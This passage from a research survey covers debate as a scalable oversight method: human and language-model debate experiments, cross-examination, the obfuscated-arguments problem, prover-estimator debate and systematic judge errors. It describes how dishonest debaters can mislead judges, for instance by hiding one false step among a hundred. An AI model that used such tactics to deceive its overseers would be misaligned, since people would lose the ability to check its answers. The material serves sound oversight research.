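The 2022 and 2023 experiments differed in almost every respect, including what they compared. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues measured what arguments add to quotations that both sides have chosen. In 2023, Michael and colleagues measured what an opponent adds to a consultant who is wrong half the time and picks all the quotations. Both results could be true if the opponent helps mainly by showing the judge passages that a dishonest consultant would leave out. The 2023 experiment could not test this because it had no judges who saw the debaters' quotations without their arguments.

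**Verified quotation** is the only feature whose effect an experiment isolated. In the single-turn study, quotations raised accuracy by about five points. They can't explain why the later result was better, since all three experiments used them. In 2023, consultants also quoted more per round than debaters, and their judges did worse. Checking that a quotation is accurate also doesn't settle what it means. In one debate, a quotation described a killer only as "the woman", and the debaters argued over which woman it was. The debater with the correct answer lied about her identity, was caught and lost.

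**The judge's questions** can't explain the gap between debate and consultancy, because judges could ask questions in both. The questions may have made the 2023 debates better than the 2022 ones, but the only evidence is the researchers' impression of their pilots, for which they did not report accuracy.

The case for **skilled debaters** rests on the comparison with GPT-4. Judges were more accurate with people than with GPT-4 in debate (84% against 78%) and less accurate in consultancy (74% against 80%). Supporters of debate would hope for this pattern, since it suggests that debate could keep working as debaters improve, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 also differed from the students in more than skill. It repeated its own quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and honest. Judges answered correctly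 87% of the time when GPT-4 was a dishonest consultant, compared with 60% when a person was. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how the same group again found models bad at defending wrong answers when non-programmers judged them arguing about code. Judges got 19 of 20 consultancies right, which left almost no room for debate to do better, and the researchers dropped the project. None of the experiments compared freelance writers with trained debaters under the same rules.

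There is little evidence on whether a **longer exchange** helps. Only the two-turn study added a turn while keeping the judges and questions the same, and it found no benefit. In the 2023 debates, the judges chose the length and probably asked for more rounds when a question was hard, so comparing short debates with long ones would be misleading. Michael and colleagues also suggest that the possibility of another round kept debaters honest, since the opponent might get to reply. If so, even a debate that ends after one round could benefit from not having a fixed end.

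Hiding the story may matter more than any of these, because a judge who can't look things up has to rely on the debaters. Kenton and colleagues later found something similar in training, where an extra rebuttal helped weaker judges more. But in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which also used long texts, judges were equally accurate after one turn and two.

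Separating these effects takes many debates on the same questions with the number of rounds fixed in advance, which is slow and expensive with human debaters. Researchers have since mostly used models as debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges reached 88% accuracy. Newer work with human judges also uses model debaters. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) fixes the length at three rounds.

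## Language-model debates with a fixed number of rounds

When language models debate, researchers can run the same question for one, three or six rounds and change nothing else. Two studies in 2024 and a smaller one in 2025 made such comparisons, and longer debates did not make judges noticeably more accurate in any of them. The debaters were ordinary chat models that were instructed to argue but not trained to do so.

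### Three rounds about a hidden story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) again hid QuALITY stories from the judge. Each debater defended an assigned answer for three rounds, with both giving their speeches simultaneously in each round, before the judge gave a verdict. Debaters could write up to 150 words per speech and consultants up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words of argument in either protocol.

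A program compared each quotation with the story and labelled it verified or unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Under the first set of instructions, model judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones, and getting them to obey took some work.

The main results come from GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, with best-of-16 sampling. A second copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which hadn't seen the story, chose the most persuasive of the 16 drafts of each speech. The opponent's speech for that round did not exist yet, so the second copy read each draft next to a stock reply in which the opponent only claimed to be right.

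| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |

Each question had two possible answers, so a model judge without a transcript could only guess. The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 21 paid judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The figure for people who could read the full story is an estimate based on readers in the original QuALITY study.

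Khan and colleagues also measured how persuasive each debater was, using the Elo ratings of chess. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

GPT-4-Turbo, using the best of 16 drafts, was rated 141 points above Claude 2.1 without draft selection, so it should win about 69% of their debates. Every debater argued for both right and wrong answers, so a high rating also required skill at defending wrong ones. Even so, when debaters faced copies of themselves, judges were more accurate if the debaters were more persuasive. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because choosing the best of several drafts helped consultants more when they argued for wrong answers.

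### Longer debates did not help

To test the effect of the number of rounds, the researchers ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions, again with GPT-4-Turbo and best-of-16. Model judges reached their best accuracy after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate as a judge in longer debates but did not improve, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate after two rounds. In consultancy, accuracy rose with the number of rounds, perhaps because the judge asked another question each round and became less likely to accept the consultant's claims.

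The researchers kept three rounds for their main experiments anyway. Three rounds is the shortest debate that lets a debater criticise the opponent in one round and answer the opponent's criticism in the next.

They suspected that the debater with the wrong answer became more persuasive to model judges as a debate went on. But in their best-of-16 scoring, GPT-4-Turbo gave lower scores to drafts for the wrong answer in later rounds and higher scores to drafts for the right one. Both observations could be true, because GPT-4-Turbo was the judge whose accuracy held up, and it scored the drafts against a stock reply instead of a real one. The debater with the wrong answer may have become more persuasive only to weaker judges.

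The later rounds may also have contained little new material. Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge had chosen wrongly. In 67% of them, the debater with the correct answer had used its evidence badly. It often failed to quote a decisive line from the story, and it commonly repeated quotations from earlier rounds. In 26% of the misjudged debates, it had failed to respond adequately to its opponent.

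Questions from the judge didn't help either. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could comment after each round, and model judges did worse when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters. The judge's questions are therefore less likely to explain the success of the human debates in 2023, although the student debaters may have answered questions better than the models did.

The researchers did not vary the number of rounds for human judges, but they asked the judges for their opinions. Of the 16 who replied, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. It is unknown whether a fourth round would have made the judges more accurate.

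### Quotations, speech length and private plans

In the 2022 experiments with human writers, judges did no better with arguments and quotations than with quotations alone. Khan and colleagues found that arguments made a GPT-4-Turbo judge less accurate. It was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. If a few genuine quotations are enough to settle most questions, a debater has little to gain from a second or third speech. Kenton and colleagues noted this as a drawback of QuALITY, since it may not reward pointing out an opponent's mistakes.

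Model judges also gave higher ratings to debaters told to write 300 words than to those told to write 100, even when the longer speeches were worse, so the researchers enforced the word limit. One pilot with human judges compared speeches of 80 to 110 words with speeches of 300 to 350. Human accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in all the GPT-4 debate experiments, including this pilot, so length seems to have mattered much less to people.

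The debaters planned every speech in a private scratchpad, and the instructions for it changed from round to round:

- **Round 1:** work out what the judge needs to know about the story, plan an argument and select quotations.
- **Round 2:** list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument and find quotations against it.
- **Round 3:** list the opponent's criticisms and prepare the best answer to them.

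Debaters therefore also got advice in the scratchpad on when to rebut. Without it, they often repeated themselves or added to their own case instead of attacking their opponent's.

Khan and colleagues varied the scratchpad, a private planning step, only while tuning the debater's instructions. They ran a tournament between four versions of the instructions on 291 questions, once with GPT-4-Turbo and once with Claude 2.1. Adding the scratchpad raised both models' ratings, and for GPT-4-Turbo it helped more than any other change. These ratings measure how often a debater wins, whichever side it argues. Better planning could help an honest debater find the decisive quotation or help a dishonest one avoid it, and the tournament did not measure which effect was larger.

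### Nine tasks with weaker judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested whether these results would hold beyond stories, using nine tasks with 128 questions each.

| What the judge can see | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The question, but not the source text | QuALITY stories; BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; GPQA science questions for which only the debaters see an expert's explanation |
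| Everything the debaters see | MMLU, exam questions in many subjects; TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions; PrOntoQA, logic exercises; GSM8K, school mathematics with solutions in code; GPQA without the explanation |
| Everything, including an image | MMMU, college-level questions with pictures |

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The standard debate had three rounds. In each round, both debaters spoke simultaneously, and each submitted the best of four drafts, with a limit of 150 words. The researchers then changed one rule at a time.

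| Rule | Standard | Changed to | Effect on judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 3 | 1 | not significant |
| Order | simultaneous | sequential | not significant |
| Drafts per speech | 4 | 1 | no substantial loss |
| Judge's reasoning | verdict only | reasoning, then verdict | not significant, or worse |
| Worked examples for the judge | 0 | 6 | no significant gain |

The DeepMind researchers compared the speaking orders with only one draft per speech. They suspect that a weak judge who works through the problem alone pays less attention to the debaters' better reasoning. The debaters had a private planning step, with nearly the same advice for each round as in the study by Khan and colleagues. The DeepMind researchers never removed this step, so their study gives no evidence about its effect.

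A result that isn't significant doesn't rule out a small effect. With 128 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Pooling the five text tasks in which the judge sees everything narrows this to about three and a half points. Two extra rounds could therefore have raised accuracy by a couple of points without producing a significant result.

### Why debate helps less when the judge sees everything

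Debate beat consultancy in every group of tasks. That is a low bar, because a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A more demanding comparison is with a judge who answers alone. When the source text was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. When the judge could see everything, the results were mixed:

- **Gemma 7B** did worse with debate than alone.
- **GPT-3.5** did better (p = 0.037).
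- **Gemini 1.0 Pro** showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- **Gemini 1.5 Pro**, the same model as the debaters, did worse.

On the image questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge, and there was no significant difference (p = 0.11).

Khan and colleagues had seen the same problem in earlier trials. When GPT-4 played all the roles, debate did worse than the best method without debate on nine of ten standard tests, all except TruthfulQA. A weaker judge, Claude 2, did not improve on MMLU when it was given GPT-4's arguments.

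When the text is hidden, the judge starts with a random guess, and a genuine quotation gives it information it could not get any other way. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge who knew nothing of the story and one who had read it. A judge who can see the whole problem starts with its own answer, which is often right. The debaters can offer such a judge only knowledge and reasoning, and it has to recognise which side's reasoning is sound. Only a fairly narrow range of judges can benefit, because a judge as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them and can still fall for a clever falsehood, while a very weak judge can't tell the arguments apart.

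Kenton and colleagues examined 12 PrOntoQA debates in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge itself made a logical error. The honest debater often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to act on it. Another round of rebuttal may do little to help if the judge has already ignored a correct rebuttal.

The judge's training may matter too. Developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly, so judging a debate is an unusual task for a model. Kenton and colleagues suggested that some training in judging might let debate beat direct answers.

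### When a debater chooses its own side

To study open debate, Kenton and colleagues reused their existing debates and selected the debater whose assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. They did the same for consultants. The chosen answer was correct for 88% of the questions with texts hidden from the judge, 84% of the text questions in which the judge saw everything, and 71% of the image questions.

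A consultant arguing for its own choice convinced the judge about equally often whether that choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Debate therefore weakened the incentive to argue for a wrong choice without always making verdicts more accurate overall. When the text was hidden from judges, they were more accurate after consultancy than after debate, because they mostly agreed with a consultant who was mostly right.

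### An objection to judge accuracy

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure because a judge can be accurate without supervising the model at all. They imagine a protocol in which a model picks any answer it likes and the judge always believes it. In their test on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate, but it would still believe the model if the model started to lie.

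They propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth. They run each question twice, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. In its simplest form, the score is

log(p_true) − log(p_false),

where p_true is the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing the model argue for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing the model argue for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The judge who believes everything gives both answers full probability, and the score is zero.

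Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions from GSM8K. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged debates between stronger models, some of which had a calculator. The debaters had no private planning step and were instructed to start arguing immediately. The researchers ran debates of two and four rounds, each in both speaking orders, and scored the results with a variant of the formula that avoids infinite values.

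| | Two rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.383 | 1.423 |
| Sequential | 1.387 | 1.366 |

Neither the number of rounds nor the order had a significant effect. The judge scored 1.235 without any argument, whereas consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37. A judge who questioned a consultant was therefore nearly as likely to believe a lie as the truth.

For simultaneous debate, a score can be converted into p, the judge's average probability for the true answer. Both runs produce the same transcript, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and the variant used in the table reduces to 4p − 2. Scores of 1.383 and 1.423 correspond to 85% and 86%, so doubling the length of the debate raised p by about one percentage point. The judge's score without any argument, 1.235, corresponds to 81%.

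The objection therefore affects the 2024 comparisons between debate and consultancy more than the results on extra rounds. When copies of one model debate simultaneously on assigned sides, a more accurate judge also gives the model a stronger incentive to tell the truth. The new measure has its own weakness, because it assumes that models told to lie do so about as well as models that lie without being told to.

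### When the judge can check a few claims

The 2024 hidden-text experiments checked every quotation automatically. An experiment from April 2026 instead let the judge choose which claims to check. The experimenter had a model write descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read a description and debated for three rounds, speaking in turn. The judge saw only the debate, but before the verdict it could ask another model, which had the description, whether particular claims were supported. That model could answer yes, no or not addressed.

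The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge as large as the debaters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Much smaller judge (8B) | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for the 20-check condition, which comes from only 39. A single check raised the larger judge's errors from 6 to 28.

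The larger judge mostly erred when it checked a basically true claim by the honest debater and was told "no". In one case, it asked whether a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not a dispute, so the answer should have been "not addressed". The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater's whole case.

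Khan and colleagues warned that without verified quotations, a liar could invent a different story. In the 2026 experiment, the larger judge was right 98% of the time with nothing verified. That accuracy may be due more to the questions than to debate. The experimenter did not report how judges did on the questions alone, and in the published sample debate the liar disputes what the facts mean instead of denying them. The experiment does show that the value of verification depends on how much is checked and how reliably. A judge who sees every quotation checked can compare the two sides, while one who gets a single answer may give it too much weight. More rounds could make this worse if they add claims faster than the judge can check them.

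### What untrained debaters can show about extra rounds

In these experiments, weaker judges lost accuracy as debates grew longer, and even fairly strong judges overlooked correct rebuttals. Training the debaters might produce clearer rebuttals, but it would not by itself teach the judge to follow them.

They are much less informative about how extra rounds change a debater's behaviour. In training, a debater whose false claims are regularly exposed in the second round gets less reward, and it may learn to stop making them or to make claims that are harder to expose. An untrained model has no such experience, so comparing one round with three measures the value of what the debaters say in the extra rounds, but not whether the prospect of a reply makes them more honest in the first. Kenton and colleagues called their result on rounds a mildly negative sign and added that trained debaters might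 learn to use later rounds to attack each other's claims.

Like GPT-4 in the 2023 experiment, the 2024 debaters were bad at lying, and they sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. When a debater concedes, the judge needs only one round. Khan and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the debaters' instructions to reduce concessions, partly because concessions made judges look more accurate than they were.

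The questions may also have been too easy. In theory, extra turns extend what a judge can decide only when a problem needs several layers of objection and reply, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that school mathematics may not. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) similarly argues that the stories and simple word problems in earlier studies are arguably unrepresentative of the difficult problems on which AI will need oversight. The problem persists in a newer paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which lists among its limitations that its questions require specialist knowledge more than many steps of reasoning, and that some of its judges were nearly as capable as the debaters.

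All these debates were free-form. The instructions encouraged debaters to answer each other, but no rule stopped them from ignoring a damaging point. In an extra round, the honest side can press the point again, but its opponent can also change the subject again. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. The main alternative is to make debaters answer specific questions or argue about one part of a claim at a time.

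## Cross-examination and debates that split a claim into parts

In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI looked for rules to stop debaters from dodging damaging points. People played every role, and whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, the team changed the rules. The changes dealt with several tricks, but not with arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. Theorists have since designed protocols that handle such arguments, but these protocols also reject some true arguments.

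### From free-form debate to recursion

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) used questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes with a debate.

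At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. These debates were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered.

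The team therefore introduced recursion, in which each round is about one disputed part of the round before:

1. Both debaters simultaneously write two to four claims supporting their side, in at most 250 characters including the main claim.
2. Both write objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections they have received.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.

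The debate ends at a fixed depth or when no challenged objections remain. The judge decides only the last round, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

Narrowing a dispute may help weak judges even when the models cooperate instead of competing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had models work together to reduce a disagreement to a simple point that the judge could check. This raised judge accuracy by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5%.

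### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Recursion made ambiguity a bigger problem, because a debater could change the meaning of a claim depending on which part was challenged. In one of the team's examples, the dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). They argue that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If challenged on the first count, they list 2, 3 and 5, and if challenged on the second, they list 5 and 7. Each count is correct on one reading of "between", but together they include 5 twice.

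An honest debater could explain this trick about primes in a sentence, but the ambiguities in the iceberg debates took more text to sort out than the limit allowed. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air bubble, and "displacement" also had several meanings. The judge couldn't simply punish vagueness, because the honest debater also had to be vague at times.

The team addressed this with cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't have access to the later turns, which would reveal which part is under attack. In the example, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means. If the copy answers "more than 5 and at most 10", only 7 qualifies, and the honest debater attacks the second claim. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.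 The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what a debater chooses to quote.

People are harder to copy than language models, so the team suggested that human debaters could play in pairs, with one partner leaving the room and later answering questions about claims made before the debate moved on. The team also suggested going back and replaying the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent.

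The practical evidence for cross-examination is a few worked debates that Barnes and colleagues found promising. In theory, cross-examination lets a fast judge decide problems beyond PSPACE, again assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. The team also saw a possible problem for training. They suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because a dishonest debater does best when its answers are consistent with those of its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model.

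Later rules dealt with other tricks. If a debater made true claims that were misleading together, the opponent could make their overall implication the subject of the next round. To stop debaters from returning to the same question forever, the team deducted part of their score for choosing the next topic.

Discouraging exaggerated certainty required a change in scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater reports 98% while the other reports 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever's estimate was closer to the outcome, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score like the one used for judges in the 2023 experiment, the exaggerator gains about 0.03 points over the honest debater when the claim is true and loses about 7.6 when it is false, an average loss of about 0.12.

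### One false step in a hundred

The team could not fix the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* (2020). Suppose a debater defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps. The conclusion follows only if every step is true, and exactly one is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because they have another way to check it, but neither knows which step is false. The honest debater has to pick a step for the next round, and a random pick finds the false one only one time in a hundred. The other 99 times, the judge examines a true step, finds nothing wrong and sides with the dishonest debater.

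More rounds make this worse. If the honest debater picks a true step, later rounds cover only the support for that step and never reach the mistake. If they pick the false step, the liar can split it into another 100 steps with one hidden flaw. The chance of reaching the mistake is then 1 in 10,000 after two rounds and 1 in a million after three. With q parts per round and d rounds, the chance is 1/q^d. In the 2018 example about counting primes, extra rounds worked because the critic always knew which half was wrong.

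Repeating the whole debate helps, but slowly. With 100 steps and one round per debate, it would take about 300 debates to have a 95% chance of finding the false step. Anyone with the resources to run that many debates could check all 100 steps instead.

The judge also can't side with a critic just for insisting that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a correct argument of 100 steps. The judge would find no mistake in the steps they checked, but they would probably find none in a false argument either, because almost all of its steps are correct.

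For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A liar could divide the possible values of the smallest factor into 100 ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but reliably finding it in round after round would require factoring the number. Nobody has published a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest side might convince the judge that factors are hard to find. But for all the physics questions they were studying, they could build dishonest arguments that were harder to tell from honest ones.

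The liar doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. In the neatest version of the method, they pick a statement that is true if their answer is right and has a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They then claim that the statement is true and that it implies their answer. If the answer is wrong, exactly one of these two claims is false, and it is equally likely to be either. Splitting both claims in the same way gives four, still with only one false, and seven rounds of splitting give 128.

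Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search at random, or robust enough that overturning it would take many errors. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Prover-estimator debate, move by move

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the critic (the "estimator") says how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the proposer (the "prover") has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. The critic therefore doesn't need to find the flaw.

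1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question. The critic gives its probability that the answer is yes. The proposer receives a small opening reward, which is larger on average the more the critic agrees.
2. The proposer says whether the critic's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. The proposer splits the claim into sub-claims. An agreed rule, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true", settles the claim once the sub-claims are settled.
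4. The critic gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
5. A random draw from these probabilities makes each sub-claim true or false, and the agreed rule gives a result for the claim. The proposer is paid according to how far this differs from the critic's earlier probability, and in which direction.
6. The proposer picks a sub-claim for the next round, and the critic's probability for it carries over.
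7. At the end, a human judgement of the last sub-claim takes the place of the random draw.

The payment to the proposer in steps 5 and 7 is

w × a × (z − p),

where p is the critic's earlier probability, z is 1 if the result is "true" and 0 if it is "false", and a is +1 if the proposer said "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The critic loses whatever the proposer gains. The weight w is 1 for the human judgement and smaller in earlier rounds, by a factor ρ (the Greek letter rho) for each round further back. If the debaters split claims d times, the opening reward is at most 1/ρ^(d+1).

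Suppose 66 of 99 studies show that a drug works. The question is whether most of them do, and the proposer truthfully answers yes. The debate splits the claim once, into the 99 studies, and ρ is 4. The table shows what the proposer earns on average.

| | Honest critic | Critic lies, then tells the truth | Critic keeps lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's probability of "yes" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Opening reward | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
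| After the split | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Human judgement of one study | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Total | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

If the critic lies at first and then gives correct probabilities for the studies, it contradicts itself and the proposer gains 0.25. To stay consistent, the critic has to make at least 17 of the 66 favourable studies come out false in every draw. The least conspicuous way to do this is to give each of the 66 about a 74% chance of being true. The proposer then picks any one of them, a person reads it and finds that it supports the drug, and the critic loses 0.26, so the critic loses least by being honest.

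In the false argument with 100 steps, the critic gives the conclusion no chance of being true and each step a 99% chance, with exactly one false step in every draw. These probabilities are consistent, so the proposer gains nothing before the human judgement. The proposer can still pick a step and say that 99% is too low, but it will gain 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 0.99 in the other. That averages to zero, so the critic wins without knowing which step is false.

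### The theorem and its stability condition

The critic could give the same probabilities for a true argument with 100 steps. The proposer would then earn only 0.01, less than the 0.0625 it gets from an honest critic, so the critic would gain by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a stability condition. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever the probability of error on each sub-claim is at most ε, the probability of error on the main claim is at most ρ × ε. For the 66 favourable studies out of 99, ρ = 4 is enough, but for 100 steps that must all be true, ρ has to be 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can make the conclusion certainly false.

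The theorem has two halves:

- **An honest proposer can win.** If it can answer every sub-claim correctly and its splits are ρ-stable, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the critic does.
- **A dishonest proposer can't win much.** For any proposer, some critic with moderately more computing power can hold its average payoff to at most s/ρ^(d+1) + η, where s is the share of questions the proposer answers correctly and η is a small allowance. A smaller η costs the critic more computation.

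If the conditions hold for almost all questions, the proposer correctly answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of them in every equilibrium where it chooses its strategy first and the critic adapts to it. The parameter ε sets how closely the conditions must hold.

The second half of the theorem holds without stability, so an unstable split can deprive an honest proposer of its reward, but it can't make lying rewarding. Developers can also use this half to check how often the proposer is right. With ρ = 4 and one split, an average payoff of 0.05 out of a possible 0.0625 means that the proposer is right at least about 80% of the time, provided the critic is close to its best.

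Setting ρ to 100 would protect the 100-step true argument, but the opening reward would shrink to 1/10,000, and training would need far more debates to detect it. The bound on the critic's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), so each extra sub-claim multiplies the bound by eight. The formal guarantee is therefore practical only when a claim is split into a few parts, not into 99 studies.

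An earlier preprint defined the stability condition in terms of conditional probabilities, which broke the main theorem. Three researchers who have since become co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each sub-claim instead.

### A first attempt to train models on the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models as proposer and critic on QuALITY questions. Larger models (GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) stood in for the human judge. The critic learned from their verdicts on sub-claims at every training step, while the proposer trained by reinforcement learning at every fifth step. This schedule imitates the theory, in which the critic adapts to a proposer that has already chosen its strategy.

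Neither the proposer nor the critic learned much. With the smallest models, at one billion parameters, the critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the proposer's reward was mostly negative and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear progress either, and training the largest for 120 steps took four days. In a sample debate, the proposer's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the critic's probabilities stayed near 50%.

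Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not carry over to training, and that this is a structural problem rather than one of scale. The experiment is too weak to show that. The smallest proposer had at most about 20 updates and barely changed, so it had hardly begun to respond to the incentives. The theorem also assumes a proposer that can split claims sensibly and answer the parts, which these models couldn't do. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they used small models and shallow debates and never tested arguments with hidden flaws. Their results suggest that the reward alone won't teach these skills to small models. They recommend training the critic to give accurate probabilities before it competes with the proposer.

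### Turning away fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critic's probabilities with a simpler choice. The proposer splits the claim and says which sub-claims are true. The critic then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, which makes the proposer lose immediately, or picks a sub-claim at random for the next round, with odds calculated from the structure of the argument. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim, and the proposer loses if it got that claim wrong.

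Suppose the proposer says that 66 of 99 studies support a drug. If the majority is really against the drug, at least 17 of the 66 must be misdescribed, so a random pick among them finds a false claim about a quarter of the time. If the proposer had said 50 of 99, the majority could depend on a single false claim, and a random pick might find it only one time in 50. With a limit of ρ = 4, the critic can object to the 50-of-99 split and win.

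The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, and it is the same quantity as the ρ in prover-estimator debate. If every split stays within the limit, the critic catches a false answer in a debate of d rounds with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three rounds that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. That is far fewer than the 970,299 final claims there would be to check if every claim were split into 99 parts three times.

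In Li and colleagues' version, the critic has to understand how the argument fits together, but it doesn't have to know which claims are false. Honest play is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for each question separately. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee against dishonest proposers holds only on average over many questions, and the critic's best probabilities depend on the particular proposer it faces. Li and colleagues expect their version to be easier to train for this reason, but they did not train any models.

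They also proved that if every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final claims are all different, any method that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgements, where d is the number of rounds. For ρ = 4, three rounds and a 5% error rate, that is 58 judgements. The bound holds even if the method has access to the whole argument and an honest critic. A method can need fewer judgements only if it uses information about human judgement beyond the answers people give, such as how they arrive at them.

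A true argument with 100 necessary steps fails under this protocol unless the designer sets ρ at 100 or more and runs the extra debates. This may be acceptable in some fields. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where one error invalidates the argument, and use debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

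### When the judge is wrong in the same way every time

These theorems assume that the human judgement at the end of the debate is correct. A stable argument can survive a few random mistakes by the judge, but a judge who misreads one kind of study the same way every time could be wrong about 17 of the 66 studies. In prover-estimator debate, the proposer also chooses which sub-claim the judge sees, so training could teach it to choose sub-claims the judge is likely to get wrong.

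*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) identifies systematic human errors as a weak point of debate and discusses protocol changes that might partly make up for them.

One possible remedy is a jury. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20% of the time when they are all wrong about the same questions. Judges share systematic errors, so adding similar judges does little to correct them. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three language models scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single model. Letting similar judges deliberate may not help either. When copies of one model deliberated in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the majority view tended to prevail whether or not it was correct. A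 more varied jury might help, but it would still miss a flaw that none of its members can see.

### What a safety case would need

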